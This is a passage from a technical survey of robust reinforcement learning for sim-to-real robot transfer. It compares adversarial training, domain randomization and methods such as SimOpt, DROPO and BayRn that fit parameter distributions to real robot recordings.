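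This explains the uneven returns but not the low average. Randomized training aims for the highest average return over a range, but its policy averaged only 3,864 on the validation grid, compared with 5,659 for plain training and 6,323 for training with five adversaries. It was therefore at least 2,459 points below the best achievable average, so training failed to maximize its own objective. It may have found a gait for slippery ground early on and never found a better one.

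Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute randomization's weaker results partly to optimization difficulties. The original friction range, 0.1 to 0.9, excluded the default value of 1. When they changed it to 0.5 to 1.5, randomization produced the most robust policy. The theorems about randomization assume that training comes close to the best average performance, and here a poor choice of range was enough to break that assumption.

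The adversaries avoided this problem because their training didn't use the friction range. But they need a limit on their strength, and a badly chosen limit can also prevent learning.

### Later benchmarks: average against worst case

Vinitsky and colleagues reported only average returns, although people usually train against an adversary to improve the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues measured both average and worst-case performance. In their method, M2TD3, the adversary sets simulator parameters instead of applying forces, and the parameters stay fixed for the whole episode.

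M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst parameter setting. At each update, the program finds the candidate with the lowest estimated return, then takes a small step to improve the policy for that setting and, at the same time, a small step to make the setting harder. It replaces a candidate with a random setting if the candidate becomes too similar to another or is rarely the worst. As with the populations, having several opponents helped. In a task that involved balancing a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

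The team tested the methods on 19 tasks with one to three unknown parameters. They trained each policy ten times and tested it at ten values per parameter, or up to 1,000 combinations. M2TD3 had a better worst case than randomization on 13 tasks, and randomization had a better average on 13, though not the same ones. The table shows five of the tasks:

| Task and unknown parameters | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomization |
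|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: torso mass, one leg's mass | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Half-Cheetah: friction, torso mass | 2,610 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| Hopper: friction, torso mass | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Balancing a pole: pole mass | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Half-Cheetah: friction, smaller range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

The first two rows show the expected trade-off between average and worst-case return. On Ant, for example, M2TD3's average return was about 14% lower than with randomization, but its worst-case return was two and a half times as high.

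In the pole task, the randomized policy did well at most masses but badly with light poles. In a later version of this benchmark, the mass ranges from 1 to 31 with a default of 4.9, so poles lighter than the default make up only 13% of the range. Doing badly with them therefore lowers the average score only slightly, but it matters a great deal if the real pole is light.

The remaining tasks don't show a simple trade-off between average and worst-case performance. On Hopper, M2TD3 had the better average as well as the better worst case, even though randomization is supposed to maximize the average. On Half-Cheetah with the smaller friction range, randomization had the better worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that training for the worst case is generally less stable than training for the average. The result depends on how well the training algorithm can optimize the chosen objective,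 as well as on the objective itself.

RARL did very badly in these tests, but it used an older learning algorithm than randomization did. A version of M2TD3 built on the same older algorithm is a fairer comparison, and it had better worst-case performance than RARL on all 19 tasks.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark whose name stands for Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, ran every method on the same learning algorithm. They used five bodies, three unknown parameters per body and ten seeds. In their scores, 0 is the return of a policy trained in one simulator and 1 is the return of M2TD3:

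| Body | Worst case, randomization | Worst case, RARL | Average, randomization | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| All five | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

Randomization had the best average score on every body. Its worst-case score was better than RARL's on three of the five, although only RARL trains for the worst case. On those three bodies, RARL's average was below that of plain training, which Zouitine and colleagues take as a sign that such policies can be of little use in practice. The results varied a lot between seeds, especially for the humanoid, where randomization's worst-case score had a spread of 4.1.

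Randomization now did best on Half-Cheetah, where it had failed in 2020. The benchmark's friction range runs from a quarter of the default to ten times the default, so low friction makes up only a small part of it. The learning algorithm also differed, but the result fits the explanation that the friction range, not the body, caused the earlier failure. Zouitine and colleagues add that Half-Cheetah is naturally well balanced, so a cautious policy gains little there.

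RARL's adversary may also be stronger than the tests require, because it can change its disturbance at every step, while the tests keep mass and friction fixed throughout each episode. Tanabe and colleagues give the same reason for M3DDPG's poor results, as that method also assumes a new worst case at every step.

The method with the highest worst-case return also depends on the walker. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduces IWOCS and lists its results beside M2TD3's 2022 returns. IWOCS's worst-case return was about six times M2TD3's on Hopper with two unknown parameters, but less than a quarter of M2TD3's on Ant.

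### Disturbing the state instead of the simulator

An adversary can also work inside the learning rule. *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) starts from a method that changes how the program estimates a state's value, which is the expected return from that state. The usual estimate adds the reward for one step to the value of the next state. The adversarial version replaces the next state with the worst state near it, so the engineer doesn't need access to the simulator's parameters.

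Always assuming the worst-case next state makes policies far too cautious. In a small grid with a goal and a trap, the goal's high value never spread to the neighbouring cells, because each cell's estimate used its worst neighbour. After 12 rounds of training, the policy led the agent towards the trap. Lien and colleagues fixed this by mixing the normal and worst-case next states and adjusting the mixture during training.

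Policies trained with the new method had higher returns than those from MRPO, a randomization method that also considers the worst case. But the test favoured the new method, because MRPO had trained with varied mass and friction while the test varied body size and gravity. The result shows what can happen when engineers randomize the wrong parameters, and is little evidence of how randomization performs with the right ones.

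Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, took a related method to a real robot, the four-legged Unitree A1. They train in one simulator and ask how much a small error in its predictions could lower the value of the next state. If g is the gradient of that value with respect to the parameters of the prediction, an error Δ changes the value by about g·Δ. Over all errors no larger than α, the biggest drop is

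$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \alpha} (-g \cdot \Delta) = \alpha\,\|g\|$$

Training subtracts a penalty of this kind from the value estimate, so the policy learns to avoid situations where small errors would greatly reduce the value. In the adversarial version, the program allows larger errors in the parameters to which the value is more sensitive.

For comparison, the team trained policies with ordinary randomization, varying the robot's mass from 10 to 14 kg, motor strength by 20% either way and sensor delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. Each policy ran 50 times on the real A1. On a standing task, the adversarial method could replace randomization, while a policy trained with neither failed to stand up. For walking, randomization worked better. The adversarial policy moved all four legs and made some progress, but it did much worse than in simulation. The policy trained with neither hardly moved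 its legs.

Delay may explain why the two tasks differ. It matters little for standing still but can destabilize a walking robot, as with the Minitaur. The randomized policies trained with realistic delays, which small errors in the next state don't imitate very well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result more generally to the larger mismatch between simulation and reality in walking.

The team also found it hard to choose ranges for randomization. With a wide range for the joint controllers' gains, the policy failed to learn even in simulation, and with a narrow range it didn't transfer. The adversarial method also has a setting to tune, α, which the team raised until performance in the normal simulator began to drop.

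### Between the average and the worst case

Several methods combine randomization with an emphasis on difficult cases. One of the simplest is EPOpt, which Vinitsky and colleagues describe as a soft version of the worst-case objective. It draws simulators at random but trains the policy only on those with the lowest returns, for example the worst ten of 100. Training on all 100 would be ordinary randomization, while training on only the worst one would be close to worst-case training.

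OpenAI used untrained adversaries for its Rubik's cube policy. At the start of each episode, the program gave a small network random weights, which stayed fixed while the network disturbed the hand's actions. The disturbances depended on what the hand was doing but followed a consistent pattern within an episode, so a policy with memory could learn to compensate for them. An untrained network can't learn to overpower the policy, and the two can't get stuck adapting to each other without lasting progress. However, the network also isn't trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

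Active Domain Randomization, which Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses several learned samplers to choose the simulator parameters. (It differs from OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, or ADR.) A separate discriminator network classifies whether a recorded motion comes from the default simulator or a changed one. The samplers earn a reward when the discriminator is correct, and an extra training term keeps the samplers different from one another.

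Simulators that are easy to tell apart aren't always difficult, though Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a way to select difficult ones. Lower friction might visibly change a robot's gait without slowing the robot, and a sampler would still earn a reward for choosing the lower friction. Tanabe and colleagues therefore don't count the method as worst-case training.

### Keeping the adversary from choosing impossible tasks

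If the training range contains an impossible task, an adversary will find it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and loses points for a failed attempt. The adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. Similarly, adding ice to the floor example led to a robot that never walks.

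Their remedy, FARR, sets a minimum return λ. A setting ξ of the simulator counts as feasible if some policy can reach that return:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \xi) \ge \lambda$$

The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing any other setting. In the floor example, the best possible return is 10 on a rough floor, 5 on a slippery one and 0 on ice. With λ = 3, the adversary would avoid ice, and the worst-case objective would again select the cautious gait.

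An older method, PAIRED, removes the adversary's incentive to choose impossible tasks by having it look for settings with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and that of the best policy for that setting. If no policy can succeed in a setting, even the best return is low, so regret is usually small. Minimizing the largest regret is also the objective in the theorem on worst-case training for linear systems, and this objective selects the gait that tests the floor first.

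Lanier and colleagues compared both ideas with randomization and ordinary worst-case training in Lava World, a grid where the policy has to find a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. The policy loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, and loses 15 points if it steps into lava, which ends the episode. The goal can also be in the lava, which makes the task infeasible with their λ of −10.

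With ordinary worst-case training, the adversary always put the goal in the lava. The policy learned to jump in immediately, because searching in vain for 20 steps would have lost more points. Randomization led to the same behaviour, since most of the possible goals were in the lava. With the regret objective, the adversary chose mostly safe goals but still some in the lava. Lava goals still have some regret, because a policy that searches in vain loses 20 points, while the best policy for a lava goal loses only about 15. FARR's adversary avoided lava goals, and FARR's policy had the best worst-case return on safe goals.

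The team also tested the methods on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker with random horizontal forces, using three values of λ for each body. Ordinary worst-case training consistently failed because the adversary chose forces that no policy could withstand. FARR generally gave the best worst-case return over the feasible settings. At the highest λ, however, the regret objective was also adequate on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, and randomization was adequate on Hopper. The regret objective was therefore not consistently better than plain randomization for this purpose.

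These tests favor FARR, because the team scored every method on the settings defined by λ, and only FARR used λ in training. FARR also requires a lot of computation, because the program has to train a separate policy for each setting to find out whether it is feasible. The regret objective needs the same extra training to estimate the best return. In these experiments, the program proposed new settings at random and then calculated how often the adversary should use each one. Random search would become much harder with dozens of parameters, as on a real robot.

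## Fitting the randomization distribution to recordings from the real robot

Trained adversaries and automatic domain randomization choose disturbances and widen parameter ranges using only simulation, so neither method shows which physics the real robot will meet. A few recorded runs of the robot narrow down the possibilities. Engineers have long used such recordings to estimate one value per parameter. The methods in this section instead fit a distribution over the parameters, and the training program draws its simulators from that distribution as usual.

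### SimOpt: run, compare, shift, repeat

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) introduced SimOpt, which alternates between training in simulation and short tests on the robot. The randomization distribution is a Gaussian over all the parameters, with a mean and a width for each one and correlations between them. Starting from an engineer's guess, each round has four steps:

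1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run it three times on the real robot and record what the sensors measure.
3. Run the same policy in 9,600 simulators drawn from the distribution, and compute how far each simulated run is from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the parameter values that gave the closest match.

For step 3, let $o_t$ be the measurements at time t. The discrepancy between a simulated and a real run is

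$$D = w_1 \sum_{t} \big|W(o_t^{\text{sim}} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big| + w_2 \sum_{t} \big\|W(o_t^{\text{sim}} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big\|^2$$

The second sum penalizes large deviations more heavily than the first. W sets the weight of each measurement. In a task with a peg hanging from a rope, the peg's position had 20 times the weight of a joint angle. The team also smoothed the comparison over time, so a movement that starts slightly late doesn't count as a large error.

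If $p_i$ is the current distribution, the next one minimizes the average discrepancy without moving too far:

$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{i+1}}\,[\,D(\xi)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i) \le \delta$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and its limit per update, δ, was 1 in both robot tasks. If the parameters are uncorrelated and their standard deviations don't change, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in their means, each measured in standard deviations. A single parameter's mean can then move by at most 1.4 standard deviations per update, and by less if other means move too.

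The limit is needed because the policy has only learned to act in simulators from the old distribution. In simulators far outside it, the policy might fail immediately, and how it failed would reveal little about which parameter values are right. Within a round, the program reuses the same real recordings for several such updates, which saves robot time.

### A peg on a rope and a drawer

In the first task, a two-armed ABB Yumi swings a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. In the second, a Franka Panda arm opens a drawer.

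| | Peg on a rope | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Training per round, on 64 GPUs | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Updates of the distribution per round | 3 | 20 |
| Rounds before the final policy | 2 | 1 |
| Real runs used for fitting | 6 | 3 |
| Final success | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the starting distribution, the peg missed the hole. After one round of fitting, it came close but arrived at the wrong angle. The first drawer policy pushed up against the handle with one finger until the gripper opened, and one round of fitting corrected this.

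Fitting changed some parameters a lot. The average friction of the drawer handle rose from 0.001 to 2.13, an increase of about three initial standard deviations. Ranges centred on the engineer's guess would have had to be very wide to include the fitted value. But the fitted values aren't necessarily the true ones. In the peg task, the compliance and damping of the robot's joints became correlated, because an error in one can partly cancel an error in the other.

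Chebotar and colleagues compared fitting the randomization distribution with widening it in a simulated drawer task, where only the cabinet's sideways position varied. When they drew the position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer within 200 training iterations. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, it learned to reach the handle but not to pull the drawer open. With SimOpt, the policy learned to open a drawer 15 cm from its starting position after three rounds, and one 22 cm away after five.

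The real-robot experiments compared policies trained on the fitted distribution only with policies trained on the starting distribution. They show that fitting improves a poor first guess, but not that it beats a carefully tuned wide randomization range.

### When two friction values explain the same recording

A recording may fit several quite different parameter values. Take a made-up robot that shuffles along by sliding one foot forward while it pushes back with the other. On a slippery floor the pushing foot slips, and on a very grippy one the sliding foot drags, so the robot is fastest somewhere in between. Suppose its speed in metres per second is

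$$v = 2\mu(1-\mu)$$

where μ is the friction coefficient. The engineer measures 0.32 metres per second. Both μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.8 give exactly this speed.

A search for the single best value finds either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on where it starts. Their average, 0.5, would give a speed of 0.50 metres per second, which the recording rules out. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the measurement, and the measured speed is typically off by 0.012 metres per second, then the probability distribution after the measurement, called the posterior distribution, has two equal peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

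Keeping both peaks represents the uncertainty more accurately than picking one, and it also leads to a better policy. Suppose the peaks are at μ = 0.8 for the rough floor in the example with three gaits and μ = 0.2 for the slippery one. An engineer who trains for a single value gets the fast gait if the search returned 0.8 and the cautious gait if it returned 0.2. If both floors and both search results are equally likely, the average return with this approach is 5.5. A policy with memory that trains on both values tests the floor first and averages 6.5.

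SimOpt uses a single Gaussian, which can't have two peaks. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.3) as the two peaks together would draw values between 0.3 and 0.7 in about half of all episodes, although the predicted speed is at least 0.42 for all of these values.

A sliding test would distinguish low friction from high friction, which more recordings of the same shuffle can't do. If the robot is pushed to 1 metre per second and released, it slides about 25 cm when the friction coefficient μ is 0.2 and 6 cm when μ is 0.8.

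### BayesSim: a posterior learned from simulated runs

The same ambiguity appears with two parameters in *BayesSim*, by Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019). In their simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one could explain the same motion. Their method can represent such alternatives because it produces a mixture of several Gaussians:

1. Draw many parameter settings, run the simulator with each, and reduce each run to a short summary.
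2. Train a model to predict, from the summary alone, a probability distribution over the parameters behind it.
3. Give the trained model the summary of a real run. Its output is the estimated posterior.

The summary contains the average and variance of the step-to-step changes in each state variable, and the dot product of those changes with each motor command, which measures how strongly the two go together. For example, if a joint moves by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 radians under commands of 1, 2 and 1, the average is 0.2, the variance is about 0.007 and the dot product is 0.9. This reduces a run of hundreds of steps to a short list of numbers of fixed length, but any information the summary leaves out cannot help identify the parameters.

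For the cart and pole, Ramos and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 simulations, then used ten more simulations with the correct parameters in place of real recordings. Judging by their reported log probabilities, the posterior made the pole's true mass about five times as probable as the uniform starting range did, but it was hardly better than that range for the pole's length.

Another test used a simulated Fetch arm and a puck with unknown friction. When the arm could keep pushing and correct its mistakes, uniform randomization over the whole friction range worked very well. When it had to slide the puck to the target with one shot, uniform randomization did very poorly, and training on the posterior gave higher rewards around the true friction. Different friction values require different shots, and the arm can't correct a wrong one with a second push.

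All of these tests took place in simulation. A real run may differ from anything the simulator can produce, and the model then has to extrapolate.

### DROPO: the probability of each recorded step

Two methods need only existing recordings, which can come from another task or from a person guiding the arm. DROID (2021) replays the recorded commands in the simulator and looks for parameters that bring the simulated motion close to the real motion. DROPO (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) instead measures how probable each recorded step is under the randomization distribution.

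For each recorded moment, the program sets the simulator to the real state, draws a number of parameter settings, and executes the next few recorded commands with each. The resulting states have a mean $\bar{s}$ and a covariance matrix C. If s is the state that the real robot reached, its log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\det\Sigma + (s-\bar{s})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar{s})\Big], \qquad \Sigma = C + \varepsilon I$$

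The score for each recorded moment has two terms. The first penalizes a wide spread of predictions, and the second penalizes real states that lie far outside that spread. The program adds up these scores and adjusts the mean and width of each parameter's distribution to maximize the total.

The number ε stands for sensor noise. Suppose the real position typically differs from the average prediction by 2 mm, a variance of 4 mm², and changing the average parameters can't reduce this difference. The likelihood is then highest when Σ is also 4 mm². If the engineer sets ε to 1 mm², variation in the parameters has to account for the remaining 3 mm². If ε is 4 mm² or more, sensor noise accounts for the whole variance, and the fitted distribution shrinks to a point. Tiboni and colleagues suggest raising ε until the average prediction error stops falling noticeably.

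Minimizing the squared distance on fixed recordings, as DROID does, moves all the probability to the single point with the lowest error, because the average error over a distribution can't be lower than the error at that point. SimOpt avoids this because it trains a new policy in each round. A policy trained on a single point would usually transfer badly, and the real and simulated runs would then differ more.

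BayesSim's posterior is wide when several values fit the recordings, whereas DROPO's distribution is wide when no single value fits all the recorded steps. For the shuffling robot, DROPO could return a very narrow distribution around 0.2, because that value fits every recorded step.

This kind of spread can compensate for a structural error in the simulator. In one simulated test, the team set the torso of the one-legged Hopper 1 kg too light and let the methods adjust only its other three masses. DROPO gave these masses standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg, and the resulting policies did almost as well on the Hopper with the correct torso mass as policies trained on it directly. Policies trained with DROID's point estimates transferred much worse. BayesSim's distributions were about 1.5 kg wide, and with policies trained on them the Hopper moved forward cautiously and slowly.

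### Two tests of DROPO on real arms

In the first test on a real robot, a Kuka arm had to hit a hockey puck so that the puck stopped at a target. The program fitted 18 parameters from five random shots of 7.5 seconds each. DROPO and DROID both did much better than uniform ranges, with no significant difference between them. The arm can't correct a shot after the hit, so training on varied physics loses much of its advantage.

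In the second test, a Panda arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. The team fitted five parameters to a recording of about 13 seconds in which a person guided the arm. DROPO's policies consistently brought the box closer to the target than those from DROID, BayesSim and uniform ranges. In the best case, DROPO's policy brought it to within 2 cm.

DROPO's lead in the box task probably came from a better estimate rather than from randomization. The two methods placed the box's centre of mass about 4 cm apart along one axis. DROPO's fitted distribution was also extremely narrow, with a standard deviation of about 0.01% of the mean for the box's mass and less than 1% for its friction. Variation this small can hardly have made the policy more robust, although Tiboni and colleagues take the result as support for combining measurement with randomization.

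A simulated version of the box task gives better evidence for width because the physics actually changed from run to run. DROPO estimated a spread of 0.11 kg in the mass, less than the true 0.3 kg, and its policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true distribution. DROID's policies did noticeably worse, and even policies trained on the uniform ranges beat them.

BayesSim's problem with unfamiliar data appeared with the real box. One version of its model placed the centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle in both directions, well outside the box. The simulator moved this impossible value back inside the box, so some of the resulting policies still partly worked.

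### BayRn: choosing the distribution by its results

A distribution that reproduces the robot's motion may not be the best one for training. BayRn (Bayesian Domain Randomization) searches directly for the distribution that produces the policy with the highest return on the real robot, without comparing motions. It treats choosing a distribution, training a policy and measuring its return on the robot as a single function that is slow to evaluate.

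Each trial takes a full training run, so BayRn chooses trials using a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the results so far. The model estimates the expected return of each untried distribution and the uncertainty of that estimate. The next trial uses a distribution with a high expected return or high uncertainty. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports higher median performance and less variation than the baselines on two real robot tasks.

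BayRn can settle on physically wrong parameters if they lead to a good policy. That can be an advantage when the simulator has structural errors. The drawback is how little it learns per trial, since each one adds a single number, the return, while the other methods use every sensor reading. The methods also differ in what has to be measurable on the robot:

| Method | What it optimizes or estimates | Data from the robot | New runs while fitting |
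|---|---|---|---|
| SimOpt | Distance between real and simulated runs | Part of the state | Yes |
| BayesSim | Posterior given a summary of the run | Recorded states and commands | No |
| DROID | Distance after replaying the commands | Recorded states and commands | No |
| DROPO | Likelihood of each recorded step | The full state | No |
| BayRn | Return on the robot | The return of each run | Yes |

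DROPO's need to set the simulator to the real state halfway through a swing would be a serious obstacle for the peg on the rope, because the camera follows the peg but not the bends in the rope. BayesSim's original version also needs the policy that produced the recordings, because it runs that policy in its simulations. The guided box recording had no such policy, so the DROPO team replayed the recorded commands instead.

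### Four methods on the same tasks

In *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2023) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO in sim-to-sim tests on four bodies: Hopper (4 unknown parameters), Half-Cheetah (8), the two-legged Walker (13) and a humanoid (30). Each method could use at most five runs of 200 steps, about ten seconds of movement in total. DROID and DROPO received the runs SimOpt had collected, so that all three used the same data.

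The second simulator, which stood in for the robot, differed from the first in one of three ways:

| Difference | SimOpt | DROPO | DROID | BayRn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters only | Solved all four tasks within five runs | Solved all four with one run | Unstable on Walker | Fell short with eight or more parameters |
| Noisy recordings as well | Weaker on the harder tasks | Solved all four with one run | Sometimes failed on Walker | Same problem |
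| Some parameters fixed 20% too low | Solved all but the humanoid | Best overall | Poor matches on the harder tasks | Best on Hopper |

BayRn had a head start because its statistical model began with the results of ten policies trained on random uniform ranges. The team didn't run it on the humanoid, since Gaussian processes work poorly with that many parameters.

DROPO took noticeably longer to run than the methods it beat, and the engineer had to repeat the fitting several times to choose ε. Simulated tests also suit DROPO because the full state is always available. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki helped develop both DROPO and the benchmark, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

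### Dependence on the current policy

SimOpt and BayRn collect new data with their current policy. If a SimOpt policy makes the robot fall immediately, or wave its arm without touching the object, the recording contains little information about the parameters. The next distribution and policy may then be no better. Tiboni and colleagues think this happened with the humanoid. They also tested a version of SimOpt that collected all five runs with its first, poor policy. It failed on Walker, where the normal version succeeded with the same number of runs.

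Using old recordings avoids this loop and the risk of running half-trained policies on the robot. But recordings only reveal parameters that affect the recorded motion, so no method can infer a box's friction from a recording in which the box never moves. On Hopper, given enough data, it made little difference whether the recordings came from random actions or trained policies. On Walker, DROID depended much more on the quality of the recordings than DROPO did.

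### Why replaying commands can fail

DROID's results on Walker sometimes got worse with more data. The likely cause is open-loop replay, executing the recorded commands in order regardless of what the simulated robot does. Each command was a response to the robot's state at the time it was recorded. In a simulator with slightly different masses, the Walker starts to tip, the next command doesn't correct this, and the robot falls. From then on, the distance between the real and simulated runs mostly measures how the robot fell.

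If an error grows by 5% per step, a 1 mm mismatch would reach 17 metres after 200 steps, provided the robot had room to move that far. Long before then, a small improvement in the parameters would no longer show up in the total distance.

DROPO replays the same commands but resets the simulator to the recorded state every few steps. With a reset every five steps, the 1 mm error never grows beyond 1.3 mm. SimOpt runs the policy itself in the simulator, so the policy can respond when the simulated robot starts to tip.

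Running the policy has a second benefit, which Chebotar and colleagues noticed in their simulated drawer task. SimOpt could still make useful updates when they removed the cabinet's sideways position from the discrepancy. The policy moves the arm towards the handle, so the joint angles contain information about where the cabinet is. In an open-loop replay, the arm would follow much the same path wherever the cabinet stood.

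### What recordings can guarantee

Fickinger and colleagues analyse an idealized version of DROPO, which fits a Gaussian distribution to N recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters as N grows, under these conditions:

- The real system is one of the simulators, and its parameters lie within a known, bounded region.
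- The probability densities of the next state are bounded and change continuously with the parameters.
- Every recorded transition has at least some fixed minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- Only the true parameters can reproduce the behaviour in the recordings.

With a perfect simulator and unlimited informative data, the fitted distribution narrows to a single estimate, leaving nothing to randomize.

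The continuity condition only requires that a small change in mass or friction change the transition probabilities slightly, so it can hold even though a foot hitting the ground changes the motion abruptly. The third condition is stricter and excludes even ordinary Gaussian noise, so Fickinger and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem in which very improbable transitions only have to be sufficiently rare. They also relax the requirement that transitions be independent, since consecutive steps of a real recording never are.

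The last condition fails for the shuffling robot. When it fails, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, here a point at 0.2 and a point at 0.8. The theorem doesn't determine which of them the estimate ends up near. Only different recordings, such as one of the robot sliding to a stop, can remove the ambiguity.

If the real system isn't among the simulators, the fitted distribution approaches the best available approximation. For a policy π that acts for H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss on the robot then satisfies

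$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \text{Gap}_{\text{fitted}}(\pi) + 2H^2\Delta$$

The first term on the right is how far π falls short of the best policy in the fitted simulator. Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the real and fitted systems give to any event at the next step. (The theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2.)

For an episode of 200 steps, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.0025. This is hard to satisfy because, without noise, two systems that put the robot's foot a hundredth of a millimetre apart already have a Δ of 1. The bound is also limited to simulators that redraw their parameters at every step, whereas most training programs draw them once per episode.

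None of these results gives the number of recordings needed to keep the loss of return acceptable, or even a rate like the one Fujinami and colleagues derived for linear systems.

### Ranges proposed by a language model

SimOpt, DROPO and BayRn all need an engineer to choose the parameters and supply a first guess or a search region. DrEureka (2024) uses a large language model for part of this job. The language model first writes a reward function, which DrEureka uses to train a policy in simulation. DrEureka then varies one simulator parameter at a time and records the range over which the policy still works. The language model uses these limits to propose which parameters to randomize and over what ranges.

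The middle step resembles the sim-to-sim test that Xie and colleagues recommend for walking robots. Xie and colleagues compare the limits with measurements of the robot, whereas DrEureka relies on the language model's general knowledge of what is physically plausible. DrEureka's policies were competitive with those from manually designed rewards and ranges on a walking four-legged robot and a robot hand turning a cube. It also trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

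DrEureka uses a language model to propose randomization ranges, without recordings from the robot. The model's ranges may reflect the usual friction of rubber on wood, but the model has no information about a worn motor on a particular robot. The proposed ranges could still serve as the starting distribution for SimOpt, which needs only a few real runs to correct it.

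## Measuring the robot or widening the range

Methods that fit a distribution to recordings still train on randomized simulators. A simpler option is to estimate a single value for each parameter and train in a simulator that uses those values. Whether randomizing around the estimates also helps depends on how inaccurate the simulator still is.

### A pendulum with unknown mass and length

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this sim-to-sim on a pendulum with a weak motor. A second simulator with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5 stood in for the robot. The engineer's first guess was 1.0 for both.

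For a weight at the end of a light rod, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot{\varphi} = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\varphi + \frac{u}{m\ell^2}$$

where φ is the angle from upright and u the motor's torque. The effect of gravity depends only on the length ℓ, and the effect of the motor depends on mℓ², so a recording that contains both effects can reveal both parameters. The first guess was far off, because mℓ² is 4.5 for the hidden pendulum and 1 for the guess. The same torque accelerates the hidden pendulum less than a quarter as much.

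Rizvi and Tomar estimated mass and length in three steps:

1. Apply random torques of up to 2 newton-metres in either direction and record the motion, with noise added to the angular velocity.
2. For each of 61 × 61 combinations of mass and length between 0.3 and 3.0, predict every next angular velocity from the recorded state and torque.
3. Keep the combination with the smallest prediction error.

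They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomization from 0 to 50% on either side of the estimate. With an estimated mass of 2.0 and a width of 50%, for example, the program drew masses between 1.0 and 3.0. Five settings of each and ten random seeds made 250 training runs. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

| Measurement runs | Randomization | Return on the hidden pendulum |
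|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | 50% around the first guess | −764 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | None | −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |
| 50 | 50% around the estimate | about −516 |

The first ten measurement runs raised the return by 427, and the next forty by only 7. After any amount of measurement, the widest band lowered the return by 165 to 198, and even a 20% band lowered it by 18 to 35. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 contained the true values, but policies trained on it did no better than policies trained on the wrong guess.

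The wide bands contain very different pendulums. If mass and length each vary by 50%, the largest mℓ² is 27 times the smallest, and over the full range it is 1,000 times the smallest. Rizvi and Tomar conclude that a single policy for the whole range is mediocre on any one pendulum. But they don't mention giving their policies memory. A policy with memory might have identified the pendulum from its first swings, so their result may not apply to policies with memory, like the one for OpenAI's robot hand.

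The estimates were still quite inaccurate. After 50 runs, their average distance from the true mass and length was 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the first guess. One reason is that the noisy velocity was also an input to the predictions, which biases the fit. The policies may have done well anyway because some wrong combinations of mass and length behave almost like the right one. A pendulum with mass 1.5 and length 1.73 is 0.55 from the true values, but the motor accelerates it as much as the true pendulum, and gravity accelerates it only 13% less. Without a comparison policy trained on the true values, it is unclear how much the remaining error reduced the return.

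In smaller sweeps with five seeds, the benefit of measuring depended on how wrong the first guess was. With a hidden mass of 1.5 and length of 1.2, measurement raised the return by only 29. With a mass of 2.5 and length of 2.0, it raised the return by 377, and randomization without measurement also helped. Five runs were enough for a good estimate with half the sensor noise, while double the noise required close to fifty.

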